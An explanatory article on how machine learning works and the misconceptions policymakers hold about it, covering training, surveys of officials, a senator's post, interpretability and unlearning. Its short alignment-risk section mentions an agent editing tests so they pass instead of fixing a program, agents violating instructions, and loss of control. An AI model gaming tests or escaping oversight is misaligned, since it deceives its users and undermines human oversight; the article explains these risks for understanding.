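# Correcting policymakers' mistaken beliefs about how machine learning works

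## What a mental model is, and how a trained model is made

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program's behaviour comes from numbers adjusted using data, rather than from rules written by hand, as in older programs. Developers now use it to build nearly all the AI systems that parliaments debate, including chatbots. The people who write laws for these systems rarely build them. A legislator deciding who should pay for a chatbot's bad advice, or an official drafting a test that a system must pass before release, relies on a mental picture of what such a system is and why it behaves as it does. When that picture is wrong, the law can fail to achieve its purpose, for instance by requiring a company to disclose a rule that was never written down.

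Two large scientific assessments for governments, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), explain what AI is before discussing its risks in detail. An accurate explanation is not enough to correct mistaken beliefs, because readers interpret it through the picture of AI they already have. Researchers have studied such pictures for decades, mostly in school pupils, students, machine operators and software users, and hardly at all in legislators.

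### Mental models and misconceptions

A **mental model** is a person's inner picture of how something works, which they use to explain what it does and predict what it will do next. The idea goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events and guide decisions. *Reasoning about possibilities* recounts that Craik's favourite example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a hand-cranked machine of shafts and gears that works out the tides although it looks nothing like the sea or the moon. Similarly, a legislator's mental model of AI can leave out chips and matrices and still be good, as long as it gives right answers to the questions a law raises.

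Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, reviewed how engineers and psychologists used the term "mental model" and found surprisingly few explicit definitions. They defined it by its function, as whatever lets people describe a system's purpose and form, explain its workings and predict its future states. They conceded that this does not quite separate a mental model from knowledge in general. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a review of what software users know, narrows the term to knowledge of how a system works that is good enough for trying out an action mentally before taking it. People can use a system without such knowledge. The review describes users of the Michigan Terminal System, a computer operating system, who printed their files by typing long, nearly meaningless strings from memory, with no idea what each part did. A person can use a chatbot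 every day with similarly little understanding of how it works.

Rouse and Morris report that the cognitive scientist Donald Norman described mental models as messy, sloppy and incomplete, and one person may hold several that conflict. A minister may explain training correctly in a speech but rely on a quite different mental model when drafting legislation.

A **misconception** is a part of a mental model that conflicts with well-established fact and leads to wrong predictions. *Three Types of Conceptual Change* (Chi, 2008) distinguishes it from missing or incomplete knowledge. The paper's main example is the circulation of the blood. About half the students in Chi's studies believed that blood picks up oxygen in the heart, travels round the body and returns to the heart in a single loop. (In fact the heart first sends it to the lungs for oxygen.) The single-loop model is coherent, so students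 who hold it answer questions consistently and make the same mistakes each time. They can also know many true facts. Among 22 students with this model, the number of correct beliefs about the circulation ranged from 5 to 35. Similarly, a legislator who has learned many true facts about AI, such as what the chips cost and how much text goes into training, may still have fitted them all into a wrong picture.

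In arguments about AI, gaps in knowledge, differences in values and disputes among experts are often mistaken for misconceptions. An official who has never heard of fine-tuning lacks information that a sentence may supply. Two committee members may accept the same figure for how often a system wrongly rejects benefit claims but disagree about whether that rate is tolerable because their values differ, and neither is mistaken about machine learning. Experts themselves disagree on some questions, such as whether language models "understand" what they write. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, holds that current models have functional understanding, meaning roughly that they use information appropriately across tasks, but lack human understanding. Experts still dispute this, so a legislator who disagrees with Lin has not thereby made an error.

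In these cases, a belief counts as a misconception only if it leads to a wrong prediction. Taken alone, "it understands the law" predicts very little. But a legislator might infer from it that a chatbot which explains a statute correctly will also cite only real cases about that statute. Anyone can check that prediction, and it is wrong. As the United Nations panel explains, language models produce fluent text more easily than factual text, and can present fabrications as fact. The mistake is in the legislator's inference, so a correction should address that inference and leave aside the philosophical question of what "understands" means. Lin's criterion is a little looser, counting a claim as a misconception when it drops an important distinction and "invites a mistaken inference", whether or not anyone draws that inference.

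One correct prediction does not show that a person's mental model is right. Smith, diSessa and Roschelle (1994), in *Misconceptions Reconceived*, define a misconception as an idea that produces a systematic pattern of errors. For example, some middle-school pupils ignore the decimal point when they compare numbers. They correctly say that 3.671 is larger than 3.4, but the same habit leads them to say that 3.12 is larger than 3.4. Smith and colleagues conclude that such ideas are both flawed and productive. A false belief about AI may likewise give correct predictions for every system a person has met so far and fail on the next.

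### Training in miniature

In this invented example, a legislator's office wants a program that picks out urgent letters. A clerk sorts 400 old letters by hand, marking 100 as urgent and 300 as routine. The program gives every word a number, its **weight**, and scores a letter by adding up the weights of its words. If the total is above zero, the program puts the letter in the urgent pile; otherwise, it puts the letter in the routine pile. All weights start at zero. The programmer gives the program one rule for learning. Whenever it puts a letter in the wrong pile, it adds one to the weight of each word in that letter if the clerk marked it urgent, and subtracts one if the clerk marked it routine.

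An urgent letter about an eviction in Harbour Road has a total of zero, so the program wrongly puts it in the routine pile. The program then raises the numbers for "eviction" and "Harbour" to 1. The next letter, also from Harbour Road, is a routine one about the library that ends with "thank you". Its total is 1 because of "Harbour", so the program wrongly puts it in the urgent pile. It then lowers "Harbour" to 0 and "library" and "thank" to −1. The program goes through all 400 letters in this way twenty times, and by the end its sorting matches the clerk's on 392 of them.

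The office then looks at a few of the finished weights:

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| Harbour | +5 |
| eviction | +2 |
| library | −1 |
| thank | −3 |

When the old letters arrived, the heating was broken in a block of flats on Harbour Road. Sixty of the 100 urgent letters came from there, against 3 of the 300 routine ones, so the street name was the best single clue to urgency. The heating now works, but a letter from a Harbour Road resident asking about library hours still scores 5 − 1 = 4 and is classed as urgent. A letter from a tenant across town who describes an eviction and thanks the office for its time scores 2 − 3 = −1 and is classed as routine.

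Nobody wrote the rule "put Harbour Road first". The programmer wrote the code for adding and correcting, and the clerk made 400 sensible judgements. The **training objective**, the score that training adjusts the weights to improve, was agreement with the clerk's piles, and the program scored very well on the old letters. But several different rules would have matched those piles about equally well, so the letters were not enough to determine which one the office intended.

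Engineers call this arrangement supervised learning. *Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning* (Abail, Nadadur and colleagues, 2023), a primer for policymakers from Harvard's Belfer Center, illustrates it with a spam filter that learns from hand-labelled emails. The toy example is misleading in one respect, because each of its weights belongs to a word and the office could find the fault by reading the program. A modern language model has vastly more weights, arranged in layers, and very few of them have a label that a reader could use.

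### From letters to language models

A large language model is a trained model for text, and the first stage of its training is **pretraining**. Developers collect an immense quantity of writing and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It then receives a penalty, usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For example, when "order" follows "The committee will come to", a model that gave "order" a probability of 0.01 receives a penalty of about 4.6, and one that gave it 0.8 receives about 0.2. The training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average penalty. People don't need to label the text, because the right answer is the token that comes next in it.

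Pretraining uses far more data than 400 letters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it runs through billions or trillions of examples, takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During training, the model forms internal representations of patterns, so a model trained on enough Romantic poetry can recognise a new poem in that style and produce another. The result is a base model, which computes a fresh set of probabilities for what comes next in whatever text it receives. As Lin stresses, it holds no table of ready-made completions.

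A base model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question, so developers train it further in a stage they call post-training. They show it instructions paired with good responses. They have people compare its outputs, and reward the kind that people prefer (**reinforcement learning from human feedback**). They also set it tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems and computer programs, and reward success. The objective is now to earn a reward rather than to match the next token, but training still strengthens whatever regularly accompanies a high score, whether or not the developers intended it. Post-training changes the same weights that pretraining produced. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that, since early 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training, and from letting models work through intermediate steps before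 they answer, more than from making models larger.

Once training ends, the model uses its weights to answer questions but doesn't change them. The Belfer Center primer could mislead readers on this point, because Abail and colleagues write of generative models that "the more they are used, the better they get". The claim has some basis, since developers do collect conversations and feedback and may train on them later. But a legislator who took it literally would expect a chatbot to be slightly better on Friday because of what people typed on Thursday, which would be wrong unless the developer had trained or updated something in between.

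Finally, the developer builds a product around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, now an older OpenAI model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A **deployed system** usually includes standing instructions that the user never sees, filters on inputs and outputs, and stored records. It may also include tools, in which case the surrounding software treats certain model outputs as commands, such as a search or a database query, carries them out and feeds the results back to the model as new input. Running this process in a loop, with the model still predicting tokens at each step, gives an **agent**, a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision.

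Engineers generally know these stages, but they often don't know the details of a particular commercial model because many developers disclose little about their data and methods. A legislator who asks exactly how a named product was made may therefore not get a full answer.

### Four distinctions

Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University, condenses this account into four distinctions. The article is a conceptual analysis, so it does not measure how often policymakers overlook a distinction or what happens when they do. It is useful as a checklist for assessing claims about AI.

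*Training objective and deployed system.* A model's training to predict tokens does not determine what a product that adds search, tools and a loop can do. Similarly, an engineer may tune an engine on a test bench solely for the fuel it burns per hour, and the same engine can then drive a ferry or a fire pump. The bench score does not show whether the pump can get water to the fourth floor. Lin points out that the US standards agency NIST already separates pretrained, adapted and deployed systems in its guidance on generative AI.

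*Learned distribution and single output.* A language model produces probabilities, and the product has a setting for choosing among the possible outputs cautiously or with more variety. A single output is like one ticket drawn from a raffle drum containing 70 white tickets, 25 blue and 5 red. Drawing one red ticket reveals little about the mix. The method of drawing also matters, because an organiser who always announced the most common colour would make the drum look entirely white. A single alarming screenshot at a hearing, or a single flawless demonstration, shows that an output is possible. Estimating how often it occurs requires many outputs generated under recorded settings.

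*Memory in the weights, in the conversation and in outside storage.* An AI system can hold information in three places, which are like a briefing book, a whiteboard and an archive used by a committee. The weights are like a briefing book printed last year. They are a condensed and imperfect digest of a much larger body of training material, and conversations don't change them. The current conversation is like the whiteboard, which holds whatever the meeting has put there until it is full or someone wipes it. The provider's logs, user profiles and document stores are like the archive, whose folders are kept for years but affect the meeting only if a staff member brings them in. A law that orders a company to "delete" a person's data has to mean deleting it from at least one of these places, and deleting it from outside storage does not change the weights.

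*Competence and agency.* Being skilled at a task is different from having beliefs, desires or intentions. A satellite navigation device can find a route across a strange city faster than most drivers, but nobody thinks it wants to arrive. Lin goes further and maintains that current models have no unified beliefs or intentions and no consciousness. Some researchers would contest this, but the distinction can be used without settling the question. A system may also tend towards the same outcome in many different situations, which is more than bare skill but less than a humanlike mind. Such an outcome is a **learned goal**, whether or not anyone intended it, and the term implies nothing about inner experience. Lin leaves room for this by allowing words like "intention" for carefully specified functional roles.

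### Alignment risk

**Alignment risk** is the risk that an AI system pursues ends that its developers and users did not intend, with harmful results. It differs from misuse, where a person wants the harm and the system helps, and from ordinary unreliability, such as a wrong date in a summary, where the output is faulty but the system is not pursuing any end. The letter filter is a small example of how training can produce a rule that nobody chose. But the filter only sorts post, and a mistake on one letter does not affect the next. Alignment risk concerns systems that use tools and act over many steps towards some outcome.

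Alignment risks vary widely in severity. In a mild case, an agent might edit a program's tests so that they pass, when its user wanted the program repaired. The most severe case is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. That report, which draws on evidence up to December 2025, judged that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. Some months later, the United Nations panel wrote that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and that cases of agents violating them were accumulating. Neither statement estimates the likelihood of serious harm, and experts differ widely on it. A legislator can think alignment risk is small or large without misunderstanding how a model works.

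## What policymakers have been found to know and believe

Researchers have asked American officials what they expect AI to do and whether government should regulate it. They have rarely checked whether officials know how AI works, and no published study appears to have properly tested legislators' understanding of machine learning. The evidence on officials' misconceptions therefore comes mostly from self-ratings, remarks in hearings and the recollections of people who have advised or lobbied them.

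### Surveys of officials

Horowitz and Kahn (2021), in *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, surveyed US local officials, mainly about self-driving cars and autonomous surgery. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed local elected officials before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed the offices of state legislators. Few of the questions in these surveys concerned knowledge, and those that did relied on what officials said about themselves:

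| Survey | Who answered | When | Question closest to knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 690 local officials, of whom 555 finished | October 2020 | Whether they used AI at work or at home, and whether they used services such as Netflix |
| Jacobson and colleagues | 129 state legislative offices in 44 states | Late 2021 to early 2022 | "How much have you heard about artificial intelligence (AI) before today?" |
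| Hatz and colleagues | 1,028 local elected officials (524, then 504) | April–May 2022 and May–June 2023 | Whether they would "feel adequately informed" if they had to make decisions about AI |

Most officials in the survey by Hatz and colleagues expected AI to increase surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%) and to speed up innovation (62%) between 2025 and 2050. The share who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. Expectations about particular effects up to 2050 did not change significantly between the two years, but officials were more pessimistic in 2023 about AI's overall effect by 2100. Each year's survey had a different sample, so the figures don't show whether any individual changed their mind, nor do they show whether anyone had learned how a chatbot works.

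An answer shows how a person thinks machine learning works only if people with different understandings would answer differently. An official who thinks programmers write a chatbot's replies by hand can expect AI to increase surveillance, and so can one who understands training. No one can yet mark that prediction right or wrong, and the amount of surveillance in 2050 will depend on laws and police budgets as well as on machine learning.

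The question about feeling informed is more relevant: 54% of the officials said they did not feel adequately informed, and about 30% said they did. These figures are useful to anyone planning training for officials, but they are a poor guide to misconceptions, because people who have a misconception often feel well informed. Some of the 30% may have a coherent but wrong picture of AI, like the students with the single-loop model of the circulation, while some of the 54% may know enough to see how much they are missing. Hatz and colleagues suggest that future surveys look at the areas where officials feel least informed, including the technical side of AI, and track their competence over time.

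Horowitz and Kahn scored each official from 0 to 3 on self-reported use of AI. Each extra point was associated with about a quarter of a point more support for self-driving cars on a five-point scale. They describe this score as familiarity with AI, but watching films on Netflix could raise it, and people can follow a streaming service's recommendations for years without knowing how it produces them.

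Horowitz and Kahn also asked officials to explain their views in their own words, which could reveal a good deal about their mental models. But they were studying support for new technology, so they sorted the explanations by type of reason and did not assess their accuracy. Officials with more experience of AI, for example, were more likely to give political, regulatory or legal reasons for their views on self-driving cars.

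The survey of state legislators has other weaknesses. Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 legislators, and about 2% of the offices took part, sometimes through a member of staff. Those who answer an email about AI policy are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. The questionnaire also began by defining AI as able to perform tasks "without explicit human instructions", so anyone who believed the opposite would have read the correction before the first question about AI. Of the legislators, 73% considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, and 65% preferred to start regulating immediately. Both are judgements about priorities, so neither would count as a misconception.

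All these officials are American, and none served in Congress. They answered before most AI systems now in use existed. A member of a European parliament in 2026 may know more or less than they did.

### Remarks in hearings and advisers' accounts

Legislators' remarks during debates on bills can contain predictions about how AI works. Besides running their survey, Jacobson and colleagues studied the records of such debates, including one in Idaho in 2019 on a bill about pretrial risk assessment tools, which courts use to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The bill's sponsor, Representative Chaney, said there was "no way to know how much weight is placed on a given factor". A supporter from the bail industry told the committee that an open-source system, whose code anyone can inspect, would provide the information they wanted. The legislature passed a law that opened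 the documents behind these tools to the public, with no exception for trade secrets.

These remarks imply that disclosure will show how much each factor counts. It does for a tool that adds up points for a defendant's age and previous arrests, as it did for the letter filter, but not for a large language model, because very few of the model's weights have readable labels. A legislator who had seen disclosure work in Idaho might expect the same rule to explain a chatbot's answers.

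But remarks in a debate are weak evidence of what the speaker believes, because politicians may choose an argument to win over colleagues, whatever they privately think about how the software works. Supporters of the Idaho bill first argued that the tools could be racially biased. When opponents disputed this, the supporters switched to arguing for transparency, which attracted votes from both parties.

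In a similar example from Congress, an advocate who lobbied there for stricter AI laws has told of a member of the House of Representatives who did not know that language models are not naturally interpretable, meaning that even a model's developers cannot simply look inside it and read why it gave an answer. This could have been ignorance, if the Representative had never thought about the matter, or a misconception, if the Representative had assumed that engineers could look up the reason. One sentence in a briefing may be enough to correct ignorance, but a misconception may need more. The advocate was also arguing that the field should employ more advocates, and the story conveniently supports that argument. ControlAI, which has published an estimate of parliamentarians' familiarity with AI, is likewise a campaign group.

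Kiri Wagstaff, a machine learning researcher, advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024 through a fellowship programme that places scientists in Congress. The work included analysing AI bills and training the senator's staff to use AI. In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (2026), Wagstaff describes Congress as "hungry for technical expertise" and keen to get things right. The programme had 36 congressional fellows for about 90 openings.

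Wagstaff does not attribute any particular misconception to a legislator. Wagstaff's examples of harm from poor understanding involve lawyers who gave courts citations that AI had invented. In one case, the lawyers checked the first few citations, found them accurate and assumed the rest would be too. Wrong predictions of this kind define a misconception, and these lawyers made one despite being highly educated and used to checking documents. Many legislators also have legal training, so general education probably does not protect them from such errors. Even so, the AI literacy bill that Wagstaff worked on, introduced by Kelly and Senator Mike Rounds in July 2024, proposed a national campaign for consumers.

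One reliable anecdote can show that an error occurs among legislators. That may justify adding a paragraph to a briefing, which takes little effort. But even ten anecdotes would not show whether the error affects 5% of legislators or 60%, because advisers tend to remember and repeat the conversations that surprised them. Anecdotes also can't show whether legislators make an error more often than other people.

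### A quiz for the public

There is more evidence about what the public knows than about what policymakers know. In July 2021, the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, gave 1,547 US adults an online 20-question quiz about AI. GeekWire's *Survey suggests 84% of Americans are illiterate about AI* (2021) reports that only 16% passed, which required a score above 60%.

The pass rate is hard to interpret because the score depended partly on willingness to guess. Participants could answer "true", "false" or "don't know", and "don't know" scored no points. Someone who tossed a coin to choose between "true" and "false" on every question would get at least 12 right about 25% of the time, and at least 13 right about 13% of the time. The public's pass rate of 16% falls between these figures. The score also did not distinguish people who lacked information from people who were confidently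 wrong.

The answers to individual questions are more informative. According to *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, large majorities knew that AI learns from large quantities of data and that banks use it to detect fraud. Participants split almost evenly among "true", "false" and "don't know" on whether AI can think for itself. 79% believed that AI can write basic software programs by itself, which the quiz marked wrong. AI systems now routinely write working programs, so that answer would be correct today.

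Questions about capability go out of date in this way, but the statement that AI learns from data is as true now as in 2021. Some capability questions also had no clear answer at the time. The article reports that the company's founder, Andrew Ng, was unsure whether AI could read chest X-rays as well as a radiologist, although he had worked on a system that did so in research. Systems that match people in the laboratory often do worse elsewhere, so the answer depended on conditions that were missing from the question. A quiz for legislators would need to state such conditions, or ask how models work instead.

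More recent surveys of the public have mostly asked for opinions. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), only 25.6% of Americans said that generative AI can distinguish what is true from what is false, and only 22.3% said that it makes the right decisions without human supervision. Both questions are too broad for the answers to be marked right or wrong, since a model may recognise one false statement and generate another. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), only 8% of respondents mentioned robots or science fiction when asked what came to mind when they thought of AI. If legislators are similar, a briefing that begins by telling them to forget film robots will correct an image that few of them have.

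It is unknown whether legislators' understanding of AI is similar to the public's. About two-thirds of the officials surveyed by Hatz and colleagues had at least a college degree, well above the share among American adults, and members of national legislatures have staff to brief them, so they might do better than the public on a quiz like the Allen Institute's. But they might also have heard more confident claims about AI, from both lobbyists and scientists, and come to believe some false ones.

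### Concept inventories

Teachers have a better tool for finding misconceptions, the **concept inventory**, which is a multiple-choice test in which each wrong answer matches a common mistake. Its designers usually begin with open questions or interviews and turn the recurring errors into wrong options, often in the words people used. They then try out the questions and ask people why they chose each option, to check that people who hold a mistaken belief choose the option that matches it. Physics teachers made the method well known in the 1990s with a test on force and motion.

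Mannila and colleagues (2026) have developed an inventory about AI for non-experts, and they also based its wrong answers on real misconceptions. In an invented question of this kind, a chatbot with no access to the internet or to stored documents gives a citizen the wrong deadline for a benefit claim, and respondents choose what the developer is most likely to find when looking for the cause.

- A programmer typed the wrong date into the code.
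- The chatbot copied the date from a file that contained a mistake.
- Training produced weights that made the wrong date a likely answer.
- The chatbot wanted the citizen to miss the deadline.

The third answer is correct. An official who chooses the first answer here, and the equivalent answer to five similar questions, probably thinks the chatbot is a program with handwritten rules. An official whose wrong answers follow no pattern is more likely guessing. The first official needs a correction aimed at that belief, and the second needs a basic introduction. The question about how much legislators had heard of AI could not have revealed this difference, because either official might have answered "a lot".

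Nobody appears to have given legislators a concept inventory on AI. One likely reason is that politicians gain little from taking a test whose results could embarrass them. Anonymous surveys would reduce that risk, and local officials already answer them in large numbers. Adding half a dozen concept-inventory questions to a survey like that of Hatz and colleagues would give a first estimate of how common each misconception is.

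## The belief that someone programmed the behaviour

Some people believe that an engineer wrote an instruction for everything an AI system does. They expect an inspector to be able to find that instruction in the code and order its deletion. For most of the history of software, they would have been right. An explainer script in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) points out that earlier chatbots followed strict hard-coded rules, while current models have learned from conversations, essays and other writing. Much government software still runs on handwritten rules, so an official who has spent years working with benefits or tax systems has good reason to expect AI to work the same way.

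The opposite belief is that the model decided to acquire an ability. Both beliefs assume that a programmer or the model chose the behaviour. But nobody chose the letter filter's preference for Harbour Road, which came out of training. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on what happens inside models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

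In 2023 a US senator publicly wrote that a model had decided to teach itself, and several of the experts and journalists who corrected him made new mistakes.

### Senator Murphy's post

In March 2023, Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, wrote a six-sentence Twitter post about ChatGPT that was partly true.

| Words of the post | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "ChatGPT taught itself to do advanced chemistry" | Misleading | OpenAI ran the training and supplied the text, which included chemistry. |
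| "It wasn't built into the model" | Depends on the meaning of "built" | Nobody designed a chemistry component, but text about chemistry helped to set the weights. |
| "Nobody programmed it to learn complicated chemistry" | True | Engineers wrote code for learning from text of every kind. They did not write out the rules of chemistry. |
| "It decided to teach itself" | False | The model had no say in whether training took place or what it covered. |
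| "then made its knowledge available to anyone who asked" | Misleading | OpenAI released the product. |
| "Something is coming. We aren't ready" | Not about how the model works | This is a forecast and a political judgement. |

The word "advanced" overstated ChatGPT's knowledge of chemistry at the time. According to Vice's *For the Love of God, AI Chatbots Can’t ‘Decide’ to Do Anything*, several chemists and other scientists called its grasp of the subject "superficial and often wrong". There was a surprising result behind the claim, though. *Is GPT-3 All You Need for Machine Learning for Chemistry?* reports that GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, could compete with baseline methods on three problems in chemistry and materials science without any pretraining on a chemistry dataset. The researchers had first trained it further on a few examples from each problem, so people had done some of the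 teaching.

Murphy's wording probably came from a talk. The Daily Beast's *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren't Ready for the AI Boom* cites an unnamed source who traced the post to a presentation by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns on the harms of technology. In The Singju Post's transcript of the talk, Harris says that models "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry", and Raskin adds that people discovered this only after the product's release. Neither says in that passage that a model decided anything, and Harris said earlier in the talk that he was not claiming these systems have minds or goals of their own. If the talk was Murphy's source, he turned a figure of speech about how an ability arose into a claim that the model chose to acquire it. Anyone briefing a legislator can avoid this by not saying that a model "taught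 itself".

The post doesn't prove that Murphy had a misconception. Mitchell (2023), in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, quotes his reply to critics: "Of course I know that AI doesn't 'learn' or 'teach itself' like a human." He said he was using shorthand. Someone who really thought the model had made its own choices might not blame OpenAI for them, but Murphy does not seem to have drawn that inference. Perrigo (2025), in *TIME100 AI 2025*, describes a June 2025 essay in which Murphy accused the leading AI companies of perpetrating a "fraud" on Americans. But his post went to more than a million followers, who had no way of knowing that it was shorthand.

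### Errors in the corrections

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, replied to Murphy: "Every sentence is incorrect." This goes too far, because Murphy's third sentence, that nobody programmed ChatGPT to learn chemistry, is true. A reader who took the reply literally would conclude that somebody had, which is the older mistake. Mitchell later explained that chemistry was "built in" in the sense that the training data contained a lot of text about it. That is a fair objection to Murphy's second sentence, that chemistry wasn't built into the model, but it doesn't make the third false. The Daily Beast made things worse by telling readers that "all of this is, in fact, built into the model".

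Vice quotes a note that Twitter attached to the post. The note called ChatGPT "a system of averages" and said that what it does "is not actual learning". But a language model does not average its possible continuations into one. Engineers use the word "learning" for exactly what happened here, and they don't mean that the model was aware of anything. Readers who believe that ChatGPT learned nothing may well suppose that it answers chemistry questions by looking up stored answers or following handwritten rules.

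Vice attributed ChatGPT's chemistry answers to "in-context learning", which is a model's use of instructions and examples in the current conversation while its weights stay the same. In-context learning can explain how a model picks up the format of a task from two examples, but most of what ChatGPT could say about chemistry came from pretraining. The Daily Beast compared ChatGPT to the predictive text on a phone, which roughly describes the training objective but gives readers a poor idea of what the product can do.

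Even an expert on AI policy mistook part of how a model works for a design choice. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had advised the White House, told VentureBeat that ChatGPT "puts out words one at a time as if it's typing" to seem human. OpenAI did choose to show the words as they arrived, but the model does produce its text one token at a time. Most of Venkatasubramanian's criticism was about priorities. He wanted politicians to deal with harms that automated decisions were already causing, such as the much higher rate of tax audits for Black Americans. Technical corrections wouldn't settle whether he was right about that.

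Lin describes how slogans such as "stochastic parrots" began as shorthand for limited arguments and became misleading when people treated them as complete accounts of language models. The replies to Murphy had to be nearly as short, so they had little room to say which parts of the post were right.

Mitchell gave the best correction in an email to The Daily Beast, explaining that humans give ChatGPT vast amounts of text and that it learns to predict the next token. A short reply like hers might have read: "OpenAI trained ChatGPT on an enormous amount of text, including chemistry. Nobody wrote the chemistry in as rules, and the model didn't choose to learn it. OpenAI then released it to the public." This would have confirmed the true sentence, corrected the false one and made clear who did what.

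### Looking for the rule in the source code

Suppose a benefits chatbot keeps giving claimants the wrong deadline, and a committee orders the company to hand over the source code so that experts can find the faulty rule. Even if the company complied in full, the experts would find code that trains the model and code that performs arithmetic on its weights, but perhaps nothing about deadlines.

Inspectors might still find the source of the error in something a person wrote, because people write some parts of a deployed system by hand. If an employee typed the wrong date into the chatbot's standing instructions, an inspector can read it there. The committee should therefore ask for those instructions, the filters and any documents the chatbot consults. It should also ask the company to run the same questions with all of these removed. If the wrong date still appears, the cause is probably in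 the weights.

**Mechanistic interpretability** is research that tries to work out which computations inside a model produce its behaviour. Barez and colleagues report substantial progress. Researchers can now identify some of the concepts a model represents, trace parts of the computation behind an answer and change some behaviours by intervening on them. But an explanation may capture one pathway to an answer and miss others that contribute to it. Most methods for tracing these pathways explain a single token, whereas an agent's harmful action may unfold over thousands of tokens. Even a correct explanation may not let researchers control the behaviour reliably.

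This matters for laws already in force, such as the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines whether explanations of a model's internal pathways could help meet such a requirement. Two auditors should reach the same conclusion, but the paper finds that the explanation depends too much on choices of method that competent analysts could reasonably make differently. It is harder still to verify that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, a task that *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes as "largely unsolved" even when the model's weights are public.

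In the autumn of 2026, several experiments showed that AI systems can read and write the weights of small networks. According to *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a version of the game Breakout, in one reply and without any training. The network scored 517, against 25 for a trained network of the same design. So it is wrong to say that nobody can write a network's weights directly. But this was a tiny network for a simple game, and large language models have billions of weights, which still come from training.

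Reading weights is also easier in small networks. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-6 Astra, working without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of four networks that each played a different Atari game, and it named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. Kundu also gave it parts of three language models, one trained on English, one on Japanese in Roman letters and one on computer code. When asked which language each had learned, Claude answered "English" all 15 times. An inspector who wants to know what data went into a model should therefore ask for the developer's records.

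For the benefits chatbot, the committee could ask how often it gives the wrong deadline, over how many trials and with what settings. For an agent that takes many steps, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that compliance will depend on records of inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes. The committee can get all of this without waiting for better interpretability. However, Barez and colleagues note that tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one.

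### Deleting a fact or a behaviour

A model learns its behaviour in training, so a company that a regulator orders to remove one behaviour has no single line of code to delete. Research on making trained models forget things is called **machine unlearning**. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) report that technical experts and policymakers have proposed unlearning since about 2016 as a way to honour the European right to have personal data erased. They warn that the term covers two different aims, removing the influence of particular training data and suppressing particular outputs.

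Suppose a Harbour Road resident wants the office to delete an urgent letter that it used to train the letter filter. The office can retrain the filter on the other 399 letters, which removes that letter's influence completely. But "Harbour" will still have a high weight, because 59 other urgent letters came from the same street. If the office instead sets the weight of "Harbour" to zero, the filter stops favouring the street, but the resident's letter has still affected the weights of other words.

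Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to keep the word "unlearning" for removal. If *D* is all the training data and *F* is the part to forget, they require that

Unlearn(model trained on *D*, *F*) ≈ model trained on *D* without *F*.

The sign ≈ means the two models are nearly indistinguishable, by a measure chosen in advance. Training a new model without *F* meets this standard but is often too expensive for a large model, so most methods adjust the existing one. Yoon and colleagues argue that much of what researchers call unlearning only makes a model refuse to answer or makes it less likely to give a certain answer. Rephrasing the question, asking in another language or training the model a little further has often recovered the supposedly forgotten material.

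A request to delete a fact can also be unclear. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that has to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital. Removing data doesn't guarantee that the model won't produce something similar, either. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still generate a picture that looks like him, because models combine what they have learned from other material.

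Changing a behaviour can be easier than erasing a fact, at least in a small model. Kundu recounts that researchers at MIT gave GPT-6 Astra a small language model that tended to get stuck in loops while solving mathematics problems. Astra traced the fault to two of the model's layers and edited them, which raised the model's score from 7.9% to 48.1%. When Kundu gave the same model to Claude, Claude changed only the final stage, where the model rates possible next tokens, and the score rose from 6.7% to as much as 58.1%. Edits in two different places reduced the same fault, which would be odd if a single instruction had caused it. Both systems had to run the model on practice problems to find an edit that worked.

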